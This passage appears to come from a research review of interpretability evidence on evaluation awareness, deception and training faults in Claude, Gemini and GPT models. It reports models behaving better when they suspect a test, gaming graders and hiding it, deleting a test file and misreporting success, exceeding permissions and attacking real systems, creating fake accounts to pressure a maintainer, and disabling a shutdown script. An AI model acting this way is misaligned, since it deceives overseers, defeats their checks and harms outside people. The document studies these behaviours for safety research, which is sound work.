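The first prominent internal evidence on this question came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, Anthropic's SAE analysis of the model identified features for fake or suspicious content. When the company suppressed internal representations related to evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved more often in alignment tests. Some of its good behaviour therefore seemed to depend on recognising the tests. Anthropic still released the model and later ran similar experiments on its successors.

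### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used directions calculated from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described it only as having a conversation. Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's gives a direction for each layer. Three other directions came from different wordings, including one that contrasted fiction with reality.

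While the model took its tests, the researchers pushed its activations away from one of these directions at every layer:

*h*′ = *h* − 0.1 · *v*

The researchers first scaled the directions so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of an activation in the middle layer. A strength of 0.1 was roughly the most they could use before the output became strange. To check whether the direction's meaning mattered, they also steered with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

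Suppressing the "testing" direction had the clearest effect. In automated audits, where another model sets up scenarios for the model under test, it made Opus 4.6 mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. The other directions and the random controls had much smaller effects. Most of the increase in misbehavior came from cooperation with harmful requests and harmful system prompts, with smaller increases in deceiving users and seeking power. Even with the direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4.5, though more than Opus 4.5 did without steering.

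In other tests, the model almost never sabotaged research, framed someone for a crime or resorted to blackmail, with or without steering. It also still resisted flattering users and helping to deceive them. On two sets of biology questions, suppressing evaluation awareness or refusal did not change its scores, so Anthropic found no sign that it was underperforming on purpose.

Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase in misuse. The model may be more willing to help with harmful requests in real use than it appears in tests. Or suspecting a test may be one of the ways it recognises a harmful request, in which case the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in real use. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz writes that this should not be very difficult to test. One way would be to suppress the direction while the model answers harmful requests from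 real users. If the model became more compliant, the suspicion would also be helping it refuse such requests outside tests.

### Why partial suppression leaves the question open

To measure awareness that the model did not put in writing, Anthropic had an activation oracle read 50 random tokens from each reply in the blackmail test and counted a reply as aware if any of the 50 answers suggested that the model was thinking about being tested. Rates of awareness were very high without steering. Steering reduced them substantially, but they remained fairly high even though the model had almost stopped mentioning tests in its text.

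In the first example, if suppression lowers the share of tests the model recognises from 80% to 50%, the observed rate rises from 1% to 2.5%. If the model recognised no tests, the rate would be 5%, which a developer could overlook by treating the increase to 2.5% as modest.

In principle, the developer could extrapolate to zero recognition. The rate rose by 1.5 percentage points as recognition fell by 30, so removing the remaining 50 would add another 2.5 points and give the correct figure of 5%. But the result depends on an accurate measure of recognition. If the measure wrongly showed a fall from 80% to 20%, the same calculation would give only 3%.

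Even if recognition could be measured perfectly, the tests that a model still recognises after steering may differ from the others. They could be the least realistic ones, where its behaviour depends most on recognising that nothing is at stake. Steering can also change behaviour in ways unrelated to recognition. The near-zero blackmail rate under steering is encouraging, but the model often still seemed to recognise the test.

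### Measuring awareness that the model doesn't write down

In May 2026, three months after the release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a broader measurement of Opus 4.6, using their NLA. They had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript. A grading model then checked whether each description referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the model as aware of being tested in that transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

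The control was a set of 50 transcripts of Anthropic employees working with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The method flagged two of them, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had apparently detected the topic. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The blackmail evaluation was the only one in which the model mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts.

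In one blackmail transcript, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The model decides not to blackmail him and never mentions a test, but the NLA's output includes "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The 5% line is close to the control rate, which is uncertain. With two flags in 50 transcripts, the true control rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. Evaluations with rates only slightly above 5% are therefore weak evidence by themselves.

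Better evidence comes from changes that should make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. In the steering experiment mentioned earlier, the measured rate moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

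### Why the percentages are only relative

These results show that the measure usually moves in the right direction, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. One reason is the rule that a single description is enough. Suppose the NLA wrongly mentions a test in 1% of its descriptions, independently for each token. With 50 tokens, the chance of at least one false mention is

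1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With ten tokens it would be about 10%. The percentage depends on how many tokens the researchers sample as well as on the model.

The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model mentioned the test in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the short passage where it did so. Even the tokens next to that passage often showed no sign of awareness. But the activation oracle, which also read 50 random tokens, had found very high rates of unwritten awareness in the same model's blackmail test. At least one of the two methods must be far off as an absolute measure.

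It is also unclear what counts as awareness. On SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems, the NLA's output sometimes included the benchmark's name. But a model could recognise the format of a famous problem without believing it was being tested.

A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question could prompt the model to put together clues it had not considered while replying, and because a deceptive model could lie. The NLA avoids both problems only to the extent that its description comes from the activation.

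### The tool that returned 492

Internal evidence can also help explain a single strange transcript. During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was wrong or surprising. In one test, a user asked it to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt said that users could not see the tool's output, for security reasons, and instructed the model to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

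From the text alone, this could be deliberate deception about what the tool had returned. The NLA descriptions suggested a less worrying explanation, that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception and an incorrect result only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

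They then built an attribution graph to test this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its answer, attention brought in information from both the early calculation and the tool's result. The "ends in 91" signal was stronger than the "ends in 92" one, and the model wrote 491.

The graph is useful support because it doesn't depend on the NLA's wording. It explains why the model wrote 491, which was the correct answer. The fault was that the model didn't tell the user about the conflict, and a graph of the token "491" can't explain that omission. Together, the two methods provide some evidence against planned deception, but they don't show why the model didn't mention the conflict.

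### Claude Mythos Preview

The April 2026 card for Mythos Preview used much more internal evidence. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of the card, describes an automated pipeline that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and checked SAE features for reward hacking, deception, distress and evaluation awareness.

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness by reading the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply. After removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing, it found awareness in 7.6% of the turns in its automated audits, and the model mostly did not put this awareness in writing. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign of awareness. Of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside Anthropic, seven (0.3%) showed awareness that the model did not write down. Anthropic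 cautions that the rate of false readings could be higher in real conversations with higher stakes.

The rate of unwritten awareness depends heavily on the unit counted. It appeared in 28.7% of separate conversations and in a majority of complete investigations, although some investigations ended with an open discussion of the test. Both figures describe the same transcripts, and neither is comparable with the share of Opus 4.6 transcripts in which at least one of 50 tokens was flagged.

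Anthropic also trained a probe on prompts that did or did not describe a situation as a test. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's descriptions, so Anthropic put more trust in cases that both methods flagged. In one, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refused to help a user buy highly enriched uranium. In its written reasoning, the model discussed nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a safety evaluation. In another, the model responded gently to a bank customer who seemed to be considering suicide, and the descriptions again mentioned a test. The model behaved well in both cases, but neither shows what it would have done if it had believed the person was real.

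The suppression experiment gave much the same result as before. Anthropic suppressed three directions, for recognising a test, for being monitored, and for behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour increased moderately, most of all in cooperation with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. These experiments used an early version of Mythos Preview and a slightly different set of scenarios, so they are only indirect evidence about the finished model.

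### Hidden reasons for visible actions

Anthropic also used internal evidence to examine what the model was doing when it broke rules. In one coding session, an earlier version found a way to run code with permissions it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. The stated reason, in a code comment, was to keep later file comparisons clean. But as the model ran the deletion, features for strategic manipulation were active and the verbalizer's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection", which contradicted the comment's plausible explanation.

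In another session, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, and it returned the answer anyway. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests the overreach was accidental, though a feature missing from the SAE's dictionary could not have shown up. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating became active. The model submitted the leaked number and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. It wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a reader of the transcript could have caught the cover-up without access to activations.

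In the best-known case, which comes from training, the model was instructed to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true, which had no other function in the script. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but at this point the verbalizer produced phrases such as "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Elsewhere, the verbalizer's output described guesses about what a grader would check.

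Anyone who read the script could see that the label was false. The internal evidence adds a possible motive, fooling an automated grader. But the verbalizer is a language model, and it could have guessed this motive from a representation of the suspicious variable name. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model wrote. An intervention like the earlier one that replaced "reward" with "penalty" could have shown whether the model added the label because it expected a grader.

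In a second case, the task was to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's solution broke another test, so the model deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer described thoughts about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for grader awareness. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because the theme recurred so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn such a feature. But the system prompt had mentioned rewards, so the theme could have come from there. Without an intervention, both cases support only a hypothesis about the model's reasons.

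### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Later cards kept these analyses. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it knew at the time that they were wrong. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog, adds from the card that about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading in coding environments where the grader was easy to game. This awareness seemed to affect how the model presented its work more than the code itself.

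Anthropic had changed the measure again by the time it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

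The increase is informative if Anthropic scored all four models in the same way. The 43% can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, because the 7.6% is a share of turns and did not require awareness to affect a choice. A judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice is also weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the awareness and observes a different choice. cheema mainly criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. A model that becomes more careful in tests and one that only comments on them could receive similar scores.

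An outside experiment suggests that a model may cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%.

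Without the line, Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across a wider set of such tasks, averaging about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with an exploitable flaw. This fits the explanation that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it recognises that a temptation is artificial. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and telling a model that it is being tested may not have the same effect as letting it work this out. Still, unlike a score for awareness, the experiment measures a change in behaviour.

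### What the release decisions rested on

Internal evidence has had much less influence on Anthropic's decisions than on its descriptions of its models. One important question for Opus 4.6 was whether it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, which would have triggered further safety requirements. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests for this ability, so they no longer helped answer the question.

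Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five of them first answered that the model could already replace such a researcher or probably would within three months, given better tools. Anthropic contacted all five, found that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and counted none of the 16 as a yes. It acknowledged that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

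Sandbagging would have mattered most in the tests of dangerous capabilities that determine which safeguards a model needs. To check for it there, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts and looked for scores that fell during training. It found no deliberate underperformance, but warned that this check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model did not write about. The steering experiment covered only the two sets of biology questions, which were not among these tests.

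The clearest change in Anthropic's judgement of alignment risk also came from evidence other than model internals. In September 2026, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk was still low for the next release, but describes Anthropic's threshold decisions in general as a matter of "vibes" once the data are in.

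Outside evaluators have often had less to work with than Anthropic's own researchers. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) assessed its research abilities using API access, which lets a tester send inputs and read outputs, and some information from Anthropic. METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report.

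Other developers' results are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Apollo's 50.6% figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covers only awareness of being tested that the model states in writing, while Anthropic also tries to measure awareness that the model leaves unstated. OpenAI's activation classifiers and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are meant to detect misuse, so they give no evidence about whether a model would behave differently if it thought nobody was testing it.

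## Tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause and correcting it in training

A developer that finds a fault in a model has to work out what in training caused it. Otherwise, the developer can only add examples of good behaviour and hope they cover the fault. Evidence from the model's internals can suggest where in the training data to look.

### Why English prompts got Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. Anthropic investigated this before release with an NLA, which describes activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a transcript in which the user wrote only in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was "really" Russian. At this point the explanation was an inference, since NLAs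 confabulate and anyone who saw vodka in the prompt and Russian in the reply might have guessed the same.

Two checks made it more credible. References to Russian appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did, and when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They then took five transcripts, each with a switch into a different language, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. In every transcript, mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. An NLA that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern. But the counts don't show that the model switched because of what it represented. To test that, researchers would have to suppress the representation and see whether the reply was in English.

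Because the model seemed to infer a user's native language from very weak cues, the researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. A model can fit such examples only by inferring the original language from traces in the translation. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

That discovery is the strongest evidence in the case because it doesn't depend on the NLA. It confirms that the faulty examples existed, though only retraining without them could show how much of the switching they caused. The NLA may have been unnecessary, since the behaviour itself suggests searching for examples with the prompt in one language and the response in another, and that search would have found the same data.

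### What Mythos 5 knew when it attacked real systems

Checking the training data could at least show whether the faulty examples existed. Investigators had nothing comparable to check when they asked what Claude models knew while breaking into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents in September 2026. In each, a model was prompted to retrieve a secret piece of data from a practice target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it with access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's live database.

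Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, it regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Most of the evidence for the change of view came from behaviour. When separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each tool output from the incident in isolation, they attributed 79% of the outputs to real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time. Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to the PyPI plan, after adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its sandbox about as often. Only an unambiguous statement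 that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

Anthropic used two internal methods to look for doubts the model had not written down. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. In sentences that stated without hedging that the environment was simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The second method, the NLA, gave a similar hint. Of 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had an NLA description indicating that something was real.

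Both results are consistent with the model having doubts it didn't express, but the T-lens difference is small and the word "real" is ambiguous. At one point the model wrote that it had reached a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page as having loaded. "Real" could mean that the page was on the real internet or only that it wasn't an error message. A count from sessions in which the internet really was simulated would help to distinguish these meanings.

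The researchers also ran the NLA on 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They found a stable signal of rationalization in 103 of them (4%), with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these descriptions may simply reflect the text, since the model was writing an argument that would let it continue.

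For comparison, in a second incident an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 wrote in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those answers it continued with its task anyway. The rationalization signal appeared in 10 of the 210, and Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If those were the remaining 15 answers, that finding means little, because the same rate would produce fewer than one signal among them on average.

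Anthropic calls the internal results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own. It trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But the incident showed how misleading written reasoning can be. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's claims about a simulation, and about 50% with the reasoning removed.

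### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

In July 2026, models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given them internet access. The institute found 19 such actions in 122 runs of one challenge, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. When the institute disclosed the incident in August, it was not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

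In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this question mainly by reading the model's written reasoning and questioning it directly. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either questioned the model or had it continue in a simulation.

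After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing a task influences how a model interprets evidence. For instance, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

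This is good evidence that the model's reasoning was biased, but it doesn't show whether the model represented the maintainer as a real person during the attack. The model may have done so and attacked anyway, or it may have considered this only when asked. The second possibility has some support, because the models the institute tested wrote about possible harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked. A reliable reading of the activations could distinguish the two possibilities, but Anthropic's readings were too ambiguous to do so for its own incident.

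### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning by using language models to classify training transcripts. Mild forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in about 2 to 3% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes and did not become more common during training. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that a website or application was simulated. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. Training on many simulated environments may have biased the model towards assuming a simulation whenever it was unsure, but Anthropic found no single root cause.

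A training experiment gave clearer results. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider range of alignment environments. Some of these set an impossible task and reward the model only if it accepts failure. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind but released a version without them, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now considers removing them a mistake.

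Researchers can often spot a training problem without looking inside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The habit had spread from environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

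To test the effect of flawed training environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's production models did. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it does not establish that this happened in Mythos 5.

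### Predicting what training data will do

Internal measurements have done better at a narrower task, predicting how a dataset will change a model's character. The research grew out of a surprising result in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

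In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after this kind of fine-tuning. They found several features for "misaligned personas". The most influential, which they called the toxic persona feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original model towards this feature produced malicious answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it reduced them. The feature's activity could also predict whether a model would be misaligned.

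These results suggest that the flawed code strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned in pretraining. This would explain why such narrow data had such broad effects, and perhaps why fine-tuning on just a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's alignment.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues started from a trait and looked for its direction. Given a description of a trait such as sycophancy, a language model writes instructions that encourage it and instructions that discourage it. The persona vector *v* is the difference between the average activations during replies that show the trait and replies that don't. To screen a dataset, the researchers calculate

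*D* = average of (*a*(data) − *a*(own)) · *v*

where *a*(data) is the activation for a response in the dataset, *a*(own) is the activation for the response that the model would have given to the same prompt, and *v* has length 1. Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the dataset's responses average (2, 1) and the model's own average (1, 0.5). The scores along *v* are 2 and 1, so *D* is 1, and training on the data should push the model towards the trait. The subtraction matters because a dataset of prompts about villains might score high on "evil" even if its responses were the same as the model's own and had nothing new to teach it.

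The researchers tested this on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning, the shift along a persona vector correlated with the change in behaviour at 0.76 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Screening real conversations also turned up less obvious risks, such as some romantic role-play that scored high for sycophancy.

The same vectors can limit the damage during training. In preventative steering, researchers add the unwanted direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Suppose the data can be fitted only if activations move 2 units towards "evil". If steering supplies those 2 units, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction, and the model loses the added push when steering stops. In the experiments, this limited the unwanted traits and preserved general ability better than steering the finished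 model did.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) removes unwanted directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, so that the model has to fit the data without them. This cut misaligned answers by a factor of ten without harming performance on the training task.

All these methods require someone to identify the unwanted trait or direction first. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, so it would have had little reason to screen for it.

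### Should training reward what a detector reads?

Some researchers, notably at Goodfire, want to use a model's internal signals directly as a reward. A signal from the activations might target the fault itself, whereas an ordinary grader scores only the output and can reward an answer that just looks right. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes to find claims that Gemma 3 12B had probably made up, and rewarded the model for correcting them. The resulting system was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model and did about as well on standard benchmarks.

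Critics object that a model trained against a detector can learn to escape it. The detector's readings would then improve whether or not the fault was gone, and the developer would lose a safeguard without knowing it. In a 2025 essay, Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique", which is also the essay's title, and argued that developers should train on a model's final outputs and keep their inspection methods out of the reward.

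The danger depends largely on whether the developer has another way to check the result. Anyone can check a model's factual claims against reliable sources, so an independent test could have revealed whether Goodfire's method had only changed the probe's readings. There may be no such test for a hidden goal, which may leave the detector as the developer's main evidence. Keeping a second detector out of training would help, though two detectors that read the same activations may fail together.

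Data screening and preventative steering put less pressure on the detector than training directly on its output does, because they don't reward the model for a low reading. Some pressure remains, because a developer who keeps changing the data until the detector finds nothing is still selecting for models that pass.

Anthropic similarly tries not to train on a model's written chain of thought, because this could teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. In spring 2026, it discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally done this. After the summer's incidents, it added a classifier for escape attempts to its higher-risk training environments and modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

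More precise methods are appealing partly because current ones are weak. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Mythos 5 may be an example, since it could say that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have the information about its training needed to test this.

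Newer models behave better in the institute's tests, but it is hard to tell why. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models may have become more careful, or they may have recognised that the scenarios were tests. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing that recognition, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, and seeing whether the attacks return.

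## What routine use requires and how far developers have adopted it

Researchers ran many of the analyses described so far because something had looked odd. A standard practice doesn't wait for suspicion. A method has become one when it passes five tests:

- The developer runs it at fixed points, such as every saved checkpoint or every release.
- The people running it follow a written protocol, so two teams would examine the same things in the same way.
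- Researchers know its error rates on cases like those it will meet in use.
- The developer has stated in advance how a result will affect a decision.
- Outsiders can repeat the analysis and reach the same answer.

The table applies these tests to the main methods as developers used them in 2026.

| Method | Fixed points | Written protocol | Known error rates | Stated effect on decisions | Repeatable by outsiders |
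|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse probes | Yes, on live traffic | Yes | Yes, on test sets | Yes, a flag can escalate or stop a reply | Only on open models |
| SAEs | Sometimes, in training and audits | Partly | No | Indirect | On open models, with partly different features |
| Attribution graphs | No | For building a graph, less for reading it | Only for reconstruction | No | On open models |
| Activation verbalizers | Sometimes, before release | Partly, and the measures keep changing | Only for claims that someone can check | Indirect | On open models |
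| Incident analysis | No, it follows an incident | No | No | Sometimes, through changes to training | Rarely |

Misuse probes come closest to routine use, largely because their task is narrow enough for researchers to measure errors and developers have an obvious way to act on a flag. Goodfire wants to extend the approach to reward hacking. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this kind of cheating, and probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

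SAEs and verbalizers affect decisions mainly through the alignment assessment, where they are one kind of evidence among several. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims in its argument about misalignment, and the alignment assessment is one of four supports for the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The other three are experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of the current models' training. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes, which limits the argument, so better readings of activations could change how much weight the assessment deserves.

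### What the methods cost

A probe adds almost no computation to running a model. An NLA requires training two networks that start as copies of the model under study, so the compute required rises with the size of that model. For Gemma 3 27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 576 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning alone.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. If researchers read 50 activations per transcript and each description is 500 tokens long, one transcript requires 25,000 tokens of description and an audit of 2,000 transcripts requires 50 million. Describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take 500,000. Researchers therefore read only a sample of activations, so they can miss the short passage that matters.

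A developer then has to repeat much of this work for the next model. Checkpoints are a harder problem because training keeps changing the network. Retraining that NLA at ten checkpoints would take 5,760 GPU-hours. The developer could keep using the original NLA, but would have to test whether its descriptions were still accurate. Studying neurons directly doesn't require this retraining, but someone still has to check that a neuron's description fits the new version.

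Most of the continuing work of using attribution graphs is expert analysis. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind think a team that already has trained transcoders and can generate graphs easily should treat the graphs as a standard tool. But each graph takes one to two hours of expert work, so few teams could read more than a handful for each release.

The resources a method requires also affect what researchers try first. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown while solving a series of mathematics problems in a terminal. The model was notified that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. White-box methods required substantial resources for a model of this size, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. The chain of thought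 suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation.

A more elaborate method would be hard to justify in that case. But the shortcut worked because the model's written reasoning was informative, and newer models have started to write down less of their reasoning.

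### What AI agents have automated

Agents have made it much cheaper to describe the parts of a network. At the prices Patel and colleagues reported, labelling one graph for each token of a 500-token reply would cost $25 to $300, instead of taking an expert hundreds of hours. Agents also wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose neurons for a task using each neuron's description, the passages that activate it and its Jacobian lens readout. They report that neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

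An explanation built from easily produced labels can still be unreliable. If a conclusion depends on five labels, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all five will be right only about 77% of the time.

Agents have done less well at interpreting the evidence. In the auditing games, they often fixated on an early hypothesis or misread good evidence. A developer could therefore run the tools automatically on every checkpoint today, but would still need people to investigate the results.

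### What the developers are aiming for

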